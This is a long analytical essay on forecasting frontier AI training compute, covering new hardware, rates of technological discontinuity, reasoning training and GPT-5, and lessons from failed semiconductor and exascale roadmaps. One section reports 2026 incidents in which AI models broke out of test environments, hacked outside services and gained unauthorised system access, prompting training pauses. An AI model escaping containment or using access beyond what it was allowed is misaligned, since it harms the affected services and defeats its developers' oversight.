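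Quantum hardware is also slow and prone to errors. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Google reported combining 101 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, into one more reliable logical qubit. Each increase in the size of the group roughly halved the error rate. But a round of error correction took about a microsecond, which limits each logical qubit to at most a million steps a second. An H100 performs about 1e15 operations a second. Forecasters projecting training compute to 2035 can reasonably assume that quantum computers add nothing.

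### Turning a candidate into a scenario

A forecaster needs three numbers for each candidate: its gain in operations per joule, the date when volume production begins, and the speed at which it replaces other chips. If total power is fixed, the gain and the new chips' share of that power determine the result:

capacity = (1 − share of power) + share of power × gain

A capacity of 1 is what the same power would support with conventional chips alone.

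In an illustration with invented inputs, chips 100 times as energy-efficient as conventional ones draw a quarter of all AI power by the end of 2035. Computing capacity is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 100 = 25.75, or about 26 times what it would otherwise be. Conventional chips would need about 13 years to improve that much at the recent rate of 1.28x a year.

The date production begins matters as much as the size of the gain. Suppose that owners replace a third of their chips each year, in line with a three-year working life, and that the new chips make up 10% of replacements in their first year of production, 25% in the second and 40% in the third. The new chips draw a quarter of all power after three years, so production has to begin at the start of 2033 for them to reach that share by the end of 2035.

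| Volume production begins | Share of power at the end of 2035 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 25% | 26x |
| 2034 | 12% | 13x |
| 2035 | 3% | 4x |
| 2036 | 0% | 1x |

A delay of three years removes the whole effect by 2035, even though the technology works exactly as hoped.

The 100-fold gain is also easy to overestimate because it has to apply to the whole system, including memory and communication, while developers of new hardware often quote gains for arithmetic alone. Lightmatter says that memory access and data movement use at least as much energy as computation. If they use half the energy and the new hardware doesn't reduce that, a 100-fold gain in arithmetic improves the whole system only about twofold. If the new hardware received a quarter of the power, total capacity would then rise by 25% instead of 26-fold.

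The comparison also has to use conventional chips from the same year. By 2035, chips will be about nine times as efficient as in 2026 if they keep improving at 1.28x a year. A device 100 times as efficient as a 2026 chip would be only 11 times as efficient as its competitors, and capacity would rise 3.5-fold. In 1983, IBM gave up on building a superconducting computer after more than a decade of work, partly because silicon chips had improved so much in the meantime.

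Measuring adoption by share of power can hide the number of chips required. If Lightmatter's processor kept its speed but became 100 times as efficient as an H100, it would draw about half a watt. Using a quarter of a 10 GW fleet's power would then take around 5 billion of these processors. Adoption at that scale therefore requires a large gain in speed per chip as well as in efficiency.

Finally, the new chips may be able to run models but not train them. In the illustration, a training run could then use none of the 97% of capacity that they provide. Training would still benefit indirectly. If a developer spends 60% of its power on serving users and the new chips can do that work with almost no power, training on conventional chips can use nearly all the power, about 2.5 times as much as before. This is probably the most realistic way for analogue or optical hardware to affect training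 compute by 2035, since both work much better for inference than for training. Cheaper inference would also attract more users, and serving them would use some of the freed power.

### From laboratory to factory

Past devices give some idea of which production dates are plausible.

| Technology | Early laboratory demonstration | Volume production | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | 1984 | 1988 | 4 years |
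| FinFETs, transistors with a raised channel | 1998 | 2011 | 13 years |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 years |

The next type of transistor, the nanosheet, took about as long as the FinFET. The industry anticipated it in its roadmap in 2013, and manufacturers scheduled it for 2024–2025 (Gargini, 2023, *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*). Researchers had been working on it before 2013, so the full delay was longer.

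These technologies all succeeded, so their delays are shorter than a forecaster should expect for a candidate that may never reach production. They also all helped manufacturers make conventional chips or memory, which already had customers. A new kind of processor also needs new software and training methods.

A delay like the FinFET's, counted from the 2025 optical processors, would put volume production in 2038, after the illustration ends. Production in 2033 would require a delay of eight years. Flash memory shows that such a delay is possible when a device fits into existing factories. Analogue chips therefore have the best chance of early production, because the Milan and Anatrix chips use established manufacturing processes. A superconducting processor would need different materials and a refrigeration plant. If it also needed its own leading-edge factory, which takes four to five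 years to build, someone would have to commit the money by about 2028 for production in 2033.

Anatrix took only a year to turn a Peking University paper into a chip, but the chip is a first working sample. The company still has to show that it can make the chip in large numbers and that customers want it. Even an optimistic forecaster should set the share of hardware built on new principles in the largest training run of 2030 close to zero.

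### Could it happen faster?

Optimists point out that today's chips are far from physical limits. Forethought estimates that chips can improve about 100-fold within the current technology and about a millionfold in total before they reach Landauer's limit. New principles could therefore add a factor of 10,000, and reversible computing might go further. AI could also shorten the delays, because once AI systems can do much of the research and design work at chip companies, each generation of chips would help to develop the next.

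Demand might also speed up adoption. In the late 1950s, the US government bought transistors at $150 each for satellites, where weight was critical, because they were much lighter than vacuum tubes. By 1960, the government accounted for close to half of the US semiconductor market, Gargini writes. AI developers could be similar early buyers today, since they are short of power and already pay high prices for chips.

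Sceptics can accept the physics but doubt the timing. Forethought calls its estimate a rough research note and sets aside human constraints, so its figures are estimates of how far chips could improve, not how soon. AI may design a chip in days, but factories still take years to build, and engineers have to test how devices age. AI would also help improve conventional chips, so new hardware would have to outperform better competitors.

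The comparison with transistors also supports the sceptics for now. In 1958, satellite builders could buy transistors that already suited their purpose better than vacuum tubes. Developers today cannot buy an optical or analogue processor that can train a large model, and Lightmatter's processor uses more energy per operation than an H100.

New kinds of hardware could compete more easily as CMOS approaches its limit. Once conventional chips stop improving, a new device no longer has to catch up with chips that keep getting better, and customers have more reason to pay for its development. At the present rate of improvement, CMOS would reach its limit around 2044. Hardware built on new principles is therefore likely to matter much more for training runs in the 2040s than for any run before 2035.

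## How can a forecast allow for discoveries nobody foresees?

A forecaster can calculate what an optical or superconducting chip would add to training compute, because its working principle is known. A discovery nobody foresees has no known mechanism, size or date, but a forecaster can still allow for it by reserving some probability for futures the forecast doesn't describe. The probabilities of all possible futures have to add up to one, so a forecaster who divides the whole sum among described futures is claiming that nothing else can happen.

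Forecasters can allow for unforeseen discoveries by estimating how often surprises have happened before, giving more probability to extreme outcomes, or reserving some probability for futures they haven't described. All three methods need evidence about past surprises.

### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts has collected such evidence. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 technological trends in about 21 areas, such as building height and explosive power. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how far it departed from the earlier trend, in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

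The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. This distinction matters because sparse data often leave the trend so uncertain that a point far from the best guess is no surprise (AI Impacts, 2019).

| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
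|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps. The events include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. In 1945, nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the strength of TNT.

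The trends AI Impacts studied had an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps a year each, which gives about a 0.5% chance of one in five years. This is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. For comparison, it assumes that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would be 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

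The counts also depend on a judgement about which trend to fit. The SS Great Eastern, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

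Some of the jumps were predictable. Aeroplane speeds were rising faster than ship speeds, but at first aeroplanes couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When they could, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace thinks that someone watching the trends in rocket speed could have predicted a similar jump for intercontinental missiles. By contrast, physicists believed their theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, until researchers found one in 1987 that worked above 90. Only unpredictable jumps like this one belong in the unforeseen-discovery branch, so the overall rate of jumps overstates how often such discoveries happen.

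### Why the rate does not carry over to training compute

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, which works badly for something that grows as fast as training compute. At 5x a year, a ten-year jump multiplies compute by about ten million. From Grok 4, that would mean a training run of 5e33 FLOP, 50 times the top of Epoch AI's range for the latency wall. The surprises that matter for 2030 are far smaller than the ten-year jumps AI Impacts counted.

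The method works better for chip efficiency, which has grown by 1.28x a year, so ten years of progress is a 12-fold gain. If the ratio of robust jumps of at least 10 years to large jumps is the same as in the table, the chance of such a robust jump within five years is about 0.7%. AI Impacts found no jumps of 10 years or more in the trends closest to computing, including telecommunications performance and the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It did not count the image classifier AlexNet as one either.

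AI Impacts also counts only sudden progress, but a surprise can lower training compute as well as raise it. So a forecaster also needs to look at surprises in the training compute record, including two from the past two years.

### Reasoning training and GPT-5

Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage in which they refine a model. Around September 2024, researchers found that scaling up post-training made models reason better. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), a developer could then get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

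Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, then with the new methods $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would have been enough. OpenAI could have used the methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and time, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding, so OpenAI chose a smaller model. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

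The discovery changed how OpenAI used its compute but did not reduce the total. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The largest training run by any developer also stayed near its trend, because xAI trained Grok 4 in the summer of 2025. The discovery mainly affected the best models. Most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

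Training compute grew a hundredfold between earlier GPT models. Repeating that every two years would require tenfold growth each year, which Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer was unrealistic. Someone who had counted OpenAI's chips could have predicted that GPT-5 would break the pattern, but probably not that it would use less compute than GPT-4.5.

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months. At that point, tripling it would double the cost of the whole run, so further gains would no longer be cheap. Epoch AI warned that developers might still lack the data or the training tasks for larger runs, and that "training compute" is hard to define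 when a large model generates data to train a smaller one.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Public statements about the hardware still allow a rough check. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports a similar number from Nvidia's chief executive, who said the hardware was Grace Blackwell.

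These chips can perform at most about 2.5e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 1e26 FLOP in about 15 days. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP to train, so its prediction about GPT-6 was very probably right.

The size of the increase is much less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training took 90 to 120 days, but gives no source. At 30–50% utilisation, in 8-bit or 16-bit precision, the run would have used between 6e26 and 2.6e27 FLOP, or 9 to 40 times the estimate for GPT-4.5. At 5x a year, compute would have grown 11-fold in the 18 months between the two releases. OpenAI may therefore have returned to the general trend, which would make the turn to reasoning a delay of about one model generation. Astra may also have been larger than Grok 4, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

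### The training pauses of 2026

The other recent surprise was a series of pauses for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of post-training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued.

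In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this second pause lasted 11 days.

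Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that some of this training remained on hold after most had resumed. The company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

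Pauses this short have little effect on a forecast for 2030. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they delayed all later runs by that long, compute growing at 5x a year would be about 10% lower on any given date. Anthropic still spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending is weak evidence, though, because developers have to pay for most of their chips even when they aren't training on them.

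Some published scenarios had included such a brake. In one group of the Centre for Future Generations' storylines, a serious AI accident slows training in 2028. Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios had no separate input for it. Companies had also discussed pauses publicly. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

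The pauses were therefore unforeseen only by forecasters who had not considered them. Once a forecaster has described a possible event, it belongs in an ordinary scenario instead of the unforeseen-discovery branch. Forecasters can now include longer pauses this way. An industry-wide pause of six months would reduce the largest run on a given date by a factor of about 2.2, and a pause of a year would reduce it by a factor of five. Forecasters can also include a political push for more compute. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a US national project with about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for around 3e29 FLOP in 100 days.

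### A worked example of counting surprises

Suppose surprises happen independently and at a constant average rate. Then

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

For example, a strict forecaster might count two surprises in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026: the end of the fast growth in training compute after 2018 and the turn to reasoning. That rate of 2/14 a year gives a 51% chance of at least one surprise in the next five years. Another forecaster might also count the commercial success of chatbots and the pauses of 2026. With four surprises, the chance rises to 76%.

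The estimated chance therefore depends on the rule for counting events. One rule would count only events that change the following year's largest run by a factor of three or more. The pauses would not qualify, and neither would the turn to reasoning if Grok 4 kept the frontier on trend. If only the slowdown after 2018 remained, the chance would be 30%. Forecasters should choose the rule before they look at the list of events, because otherwise they can pick one that gives almost any figure they want.

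Even if everyone agreed that there had been two surprises, two would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. A 90% confidence interval for the chance of another within five years runs from 12% to 89%. The rate may also be changing, since far more people work on AI now than in 2012.

The calculation leaves out the direction and size of the next surprise. Three of the four events in the longer list held down training compute, at least for a while, but four events are too few to show that future surprises will usually do the same.

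### Wider tails

A forecaster can allow for unforeseen discoveries by giving extreme outcomes more probability. Suppose a forecast's 90% interval extends a factor of ten above and below the median. If the forecaster uses a normal distribution for the logarithm of compute, the chance that compute is at most a hundredth of the median is about 0.05%. A Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavier tails, so with the same 90% interval that chance is about 0.9%.

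The record of training compute includes a much larger miss. Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend to July 2025 gives a training run about 50,000 times larger than Grok 4's. The normal distribution above would have given a miss this large, in that direction, a chance of less than one in a hundred trillion. The heavier tails would have given it about one in 1,300, which is still low but not practically impossible.

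This method requires someone to choose the shape of the distribution, but there are too few past forecasts to show which shape is right. Another weakness is that the tails in this example are symmetrical, although physical and supply limits make very large runs less likely than very small ones. A run 100 times larger than the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible for 2030 would reach Epoch's range for the latency wall and would need far more power and chips. A surprise would have to remove several limits at once to make such a run possible, whereas a single event could make the largest run much smaller than expected.

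### A reserved probability

Another option is to keep some probability for outcomes that none of the described branches covers. If the forecaster reserves a share r, the chance of any outcome is

chance = (1 − r) × chance in the described branches + r × chance after a surprise

For example, suppose the described branches give an 80% chance that someone trains a model above a certain size by a certain date. The forecaster reserves 20% of the probability for unforeseen discoveries and guesses that the chance would then be 50%. The overall chance is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. The 50% guess has little basis, but its effect is limited. The overall chance would be 84% if a surprise made such a model certain, and 64% if it made one impossible. Reporting all three numbers shows the reader how much the forecast depends on the guess.

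The reserve should be smaller than the chance that any surprise occurs, because many surprises leave the result within the range that the described branches already cover. If one in three surprises pushed the result outside that range, the five-year reserve would be 21% using the two-event count and 38% using the four-event count. The one-in-three figure is invented, and the record is too short to measure the real share.

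There is better evidence that the reserve shouldn't be zero. Let p be how often such surprises happen. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is p − 2pr + r² for reserving a probability r and p for reserving nothing, so a reserve does better whenever p is more than half of r. A forecaster who reserves 20% therefore beats one who reserves nothing if surprises happen more than 10% of the time.

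If forecasters set the width of the tails from past errors, adding a reserve would count surprises twice, because those errors already include past surprises. A reserve is easier to combine with separate scenarios, while wider tails suit a single trend with a good record of past errors.

### Does this make the forecast unfalsifiable?

Critics can object that a branch for unforeseen discoveries fits any result. If the largest training run of 2030 turned out far smaller than forecast, the forecaster could say that an unforeseen discovery had happened and that the forecast had allowed for it. The objection is correct if the forecaster doesn't assign the branch a probability.

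Assigning a probability to surprises makes them much harder to use as an excuse, because that probability can be scored. Reserving 50% for them makes a surprise less embarrassing, but it leaves less probability for the outcomes in the described branches, so the forecast scores worse when nothing unusual happens. The forecaster should also say in advance what counts as a surprise, for example any result outside the range of the described branches. Otherwise, they could blame a surprise for an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong estimate of chip production.

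Several forecasts together can test whether the reserve was the right size. If a forecaster reserves 20% for surprises in each of ten independent forecasts, there should be about two surprises. If 20% were right, five or more would happen only about 3% of the time, so that many would be strong evidence that the reserve was too small. Twenty forecasts without a surprise would happen about 1% of the time and would suggest that it was too large.

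The critics are still right that a single forecast for 2030 cannot show whether 10% or 30% was the better reserve. Forecasts of training compute are also far from independent, since one shock can affect every developer in the same year. Forecasters could learn faster by testing the same method on quarterly figures such as chip sales, although a reserve that works for chip sales may not suit forecasts of the largest training run.

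## Why have past technology roadmaps failed?

Forecasts of training compute go back only to 2018. The early ones estimated how long anyone could afford the growth in compute, and they were wrong mainly because of the trend they were based on. Chip makers and computing researchers have published roadmaps and long-range forecasts for much longer, and several failed badly for reasons that could also affect forecasts for 2030.

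### Clock speed

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second, and for decades faster clocks made computers faster. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001) projected that the fastest processors would run at 11.5 gigahertz (GHz, billions of steps a second) in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. The chip industries of the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan produced the ITRS together to plan 15 years ahead, and 839 experts worked on this edition.

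| Year | Projected in 2001 | Top speed of Intel's desktop processors (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.6 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.2 GHz |

The 2001 roadmap's projection held for about three years. The 1999 edition had also been accurate at first. According to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), processors were reaching the 2.1 GHz that edition had projected for 2001. Early accuracy therefore gave no indication that the projection would later fail.

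The roadmap's writers lowered their forecast for clock speed growth in stages. Before 2001, they assumed that clock speed would double with each generation of chips, which is 41% a year if a generation lasts two years. Kahng, who co-chaired the working group that set the figures, describes the later cuts in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*. The group cut the long-run rate to 17% a year in 2001 and 8% in 2007, and expected to use 4% from 2013. Over 15 years, clock speed would increase about 180-fold at 41% a year, but only 1.8-fold at 4%.

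The first cut to the clock-speed forecast came because designers had used up one of two sources of growth. Clock speeds had risen because transistors switched faster and because designers split each instruction into shorter steps. By 2001, a step lasted only about 12 times as long as a basic circuit takes to switch, and much shorter steps would have left too little time for useful work. After that, clock speed could grow only as fast as transistors improved.

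Heat then stopped most of the remaining growth. The power that a switching circuit uses is roughly

power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors could run faster without overheating the chip, a relationship engineers call Dennard scaling. If designers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage by the same proportion, capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value and the frequency can rise 1.4-fold. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 times as much power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

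Dennard scaling ended in the early 2000s because designers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, designers also have to lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on, and leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts of reduction. Dennard had pointed out in 1974 that this property does not improve as transistors shrink. At a fixed voltage, a smaller, faster transistor uses about as much power as the old one (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1), so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat.

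The 2001 roadmap assumed that voltage would keep falling. For the fastest processors of 2010 it projected 0.6 volts and 218 watts. Kogge (2011), in *The Tops in Flops*, gives the usual voltage at that time as about 1 volt, and Kahng reports that the market would not accept more than 130 watts per chip. Changing only these two numbers in the roadmap gives

11.5 GHz × (130 ÷ 218) × (0.6 ÷ 1)² ≈ 2.5 GHz

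According to Kogge, clock speeds had peaked at about 3 GHz. The calculation leaves out leakage and changes in chip design, so the close match is partly luck. It still shows that most of the forecast's error in clock speed came from its error in voltage, which few users would have thought to check.

### Transistor size

An earlier roadmap was too cautious. In November 1992, about 200 people from US industry, government and universities met in Texas to plan the next 15 years of chip technology, and the Semiconductor Industry Association published the result in 1993. Its main table, reproduced in Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps*, projected that the smallest features on a chip would shrink to 180 nanometres in 2001 and 100 nanometres in 2007.

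The industry was well ahead of that schedule within a decade. Semiconductor Digest reports that chipmakers had reached 130 nanometres by 2001, a year earlier than even the 1999 roadmap had planned, and that the 2001 edition moved the target date for 100 nanometres from 2005 to 2003. By 2007, manufacturers were making chips with 65-nanometre technology or better.

The 1992 group assumed a new generation every three years, but in the late 1990s one arrived about every two years. Gargini traces Intel's part in this speedup to 1989, when the company was four years behind its Japanese competitors and began to shorten its development cycle. Companies may also have moved faster to beat the public schedule.

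The same table overestimated how large chips would become. It projected processors of 1,250 square millimetres by 2007, with 20 million logic gates, or about 80 million transistors at four per gate. Intel's Core 2 Duo of 2006 had 291 million transistors on 143 square millimetres, although many of them stored data instead of doing logic. AnandTech's *Looking to the Future* (2016) adds that the roadmap missed a design change in which engineers moved memory controllers and other separate parts onto the processor.

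### Technologies that arrived late

For decades, chip makers expected to need a replacement for ordinary ultraviolet light soon in order to print smaller circuits. Planners at a 1987 workshop listed X-rays as an option for 350-nanometre features. Manufacturers kept using ultraviolet light, though according to Spencer and Seidel they didn't settle on it for that size until 1994. That year's roadmap still predicted a move away from optical methods but named no preferred successor.

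Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light became the main candidate. In April 2001, a consortium that included Intel and three US national laboratories presented a full-scale prototype and expected processors made with EUV to reach 10 GHz in 2005 or 2006. Manufacturers first used EUV in volume production in 2019, to make chips that ran at less than half that speed.

The delay came mainly from the light source. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 3% is left after ten mirrors (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). The source therefore has to be very bright. It produces light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second. EUV machines could print fine patterns many years before anyone could use them profitably, because manufacturers wanted about 250 watts of EUV light to print wafers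 fast enough to make money. In the early 2010s, sources gave a few tens of watts at most, and ASML did not demonstrate 250 watts until 2017.

Transistors kept shrinking in the meantime. Manufacturers put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and printed the finest layers in several passes. This added steps and cost, but it let TSMC launch its first 7-nanometre process in 2018 without EUV.

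Experts also foresaw leakage through the transistor's insulating layer. According to Gargini, Carver Mead of Caltech calculated in 1971 that too much current would pass through the layer once it was about 5 nanometres thick. Few people paid attention, even after Gordon Moore of Intel began asking about it in 1991. The 2001 roadmap suggested that chip makers might need a new insulating material by around 2005 and could adopt new transistor shapes such as the FinFET by about 2007. The material went into production in 2007 and the FinFET in 2011.

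The 2001 roadmap projected that wafers 450 millimetres across would arrive in 2013, with 2.25 times the area of the 300-millimetre wafers coming into use in 2001. By 2016, the expected date had slipped to 2021, according to AnandTech. Leading factories still use 300-millimetre wafers because equipment makers and their customers could not agree that the savings from larger wafers would cover the cost of developing a new set of machines.

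### The exascale study

In 2007, the US defence research agency DARPA asked an expert panel led by Peter Kogge what it would take to build a computer that could perform 1e18 operations a second, or one exaflop, by 2015. The machine had to use no more than 20 megawatts and fit into 500 racks.

The power target of 20 megawatts for 1e18 operations per second allows 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Arithmetic circuits alone used about 70 at the time. The panel expected engineers to cut this to 5 to 10 within a decade, but moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. The panel estimated that a conventional design would use a total of 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation in 2015, so an exaflop machine would need 1 to 10 gigawatts.

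Bill Dally, now Nvidia's chief scientist, outlined a new design for the panel. Each chip had 742 simple processor cores running at 1.5 GHz, with memory attached directly to the chip. The machine would have needed about 224,000 chips in 583 racks and 67 megawatts of power. Kogge later called even this too optimistic and cited another study that put the power at about 500 megawatts. He concluded that an exaflop machine was out of reach for 2015 and might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future".

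Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first officially ranked exascale computer in May 2022. It reached 1.1 exaflops, according to *Exascale Reflections* (Kothe, 2023). The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers lists its power as 21.1 megawatts, or about 19 picojoules per operation. Frontier came seven years after DARPA's target date but met the agency's target for energy per operation. Chinese exascale computers may have run a year earlier, but their operators never submitted results to TOP500.

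DARPA's target date required much faster progress than the past trend. The fastest supercomputers had taken 11 years, from 1997 to 2008, to improve a thousandfold and reach one petaflop. At that pace, the next thousandfold improvement would have come in 2019. About four of the seven years of delay therefore came from the ambitious target, and three from slower progress. The panel itself judged the date well. Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* reports that in its 2008 study, the panel called current trends "insufficient" for exascale within five to ten years.

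The panel's main error was about power, and graphics processors (GPUs) explain much of it. An exascale program must run about a billion calculations at once, while the largest application in 2009 managed about 100,000, according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021). GPUs handle much of this parallel work inside each chip. Frontier has more than 9,000 nodes with four GPUs each, about a sixth as many processor chips as Dally's design. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also credits several false starts and some "fortuitous advances in computing technology".

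Shortages of ordinary parts caused trouble late in the effort to build the Frontier supercomputer. The machine contains 60 million parts, and staff spent hundreds of hours on the phone to suppliers during the pandemic. insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale Day 2022 with an Exascale System Wasn't Easy* (2022) reports that the shortages often did not involve the processors, so a forecast that counted only processors would have missed many of them.

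### The internet's electricity use

In 1999, the energy analyst Mark Mills estimated that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and all computers together about 13%. He and Peter Huber then wrote in *Forbes* that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade.

Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked Mills and Huber's estimate of the internet's share of US electricity use part by part. They found it about eight times too high, which put the actual share at about 1%. Mills and Huber had assumed, for example, that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, when most drew less than 200. A later study from the laboratory found that all office and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, even including telephone networks and the power needed to manufacture the machines.

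Most of the error was thus in the forecast's starting figure. Going from 8% to 50% is roughly sixfold growth, which from 1% would have reached only about 6%. Koomey later estimated that US data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010, although this excludes users' own computers.

Mills and Huber also underestimated how much more efficient the equipment would become. Eric Masanet, Koomey and others estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the work done by the world's data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Operators had replaced old servers, run more programs on each machine and moved work to large sites that use less power for cooling.

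The correction also holds for only a limited time. US data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and current projections show that share rising quickly because of AI. Someone who learned from Mills and Huber that forecasts of computing's electricity use are always too high would have been unprepared for this.

### Were the figures forecasts at all?

Defenders of the roadmaps say the figures were targets, so missing them was not a failure of prediction. The 2001 edition supports this. It calls the roadmap a challenge to the industry and marks in red the values for which nobody knew a manufacturable solution. Experts agreed that the industry would reach some of the red values, perhaps late, and would never reach others. The edition warns that reading any number as certain "would be a serious mistake".

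Roadmap writers sometimes deliberately published figures higher than they expected. When Kahng's group cut its forecast of clock-speed growth to 8% a year in 2007, it could already see that the speeds of real products were levelling off. It kept the 8% because it feared that a forecast of no growth would stall research that other kinds of chips needed. To keep power constant in its model, the group then assumed that the share of transistors switching at any moment would fall by 5% a year, a reduction Kahng describes as "magic".

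DARPA's 20-megawatt figure was also a goal. Geist, a computer scientist at Oak Ridge, says computer makers were asked to aim for it when people seriously doubted that exascale computers were possible. They came very close to it, and the target may have helped by making efficiency the main requirement.

The defence is weaker for the semiconductor roadmap's dates. The roadmap's foreword says it "predicts the main trends", and notes to its tables describe the dates as current best estimates. Kahng reports that government agencies and companies used the figures to decide which research to fund. Other forecasts also used the targets. Kogge's panel assumed chips would run at 0.5 volts in 2015, because that was the best available projection for ordinary silicon, but today's chips still use about 0.7 volts.

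A compute forecaster has to distinguish targets from predictions, whatever their authors call them. This distinction also applies to planned data centres, a chip company's announced products and OpenAI's spending plans, which serve partly to persuade investors and suppliers. The forecaster should first check how close similar past plans came to being met.

### What to change in a compute scenario

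Clock speed stalled while other measures of computing kept improving. The 2001 roadmap was nearly right about the spacing of the metal lines on a chip. Its figures imply a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of about 28 nanometres in 2014, and Intel's process that year achieved 26. Designers used the extra transistors to add cores. Gargini says GPUs later brought performance back to its historical trend. An H100 runs at no more than about 2 GHz, roughly half the speed of the fastest Pentium 4, but does a huge number of calculations in each clock cycle.

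A forecaster should therefore project each factor of training compute separately. When one factor stalls in a scenario, the forecaster should state which others could make up for it and what that would cost. Choosing a measure close to the final result also helps. ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013) reports that printing technology had kept to schedule, but that since 2007 transistor density in actual products had grown only 1.6-fold per generation instead of doubling. After five generations at that rate, density is a third of what the printing schedule implies.

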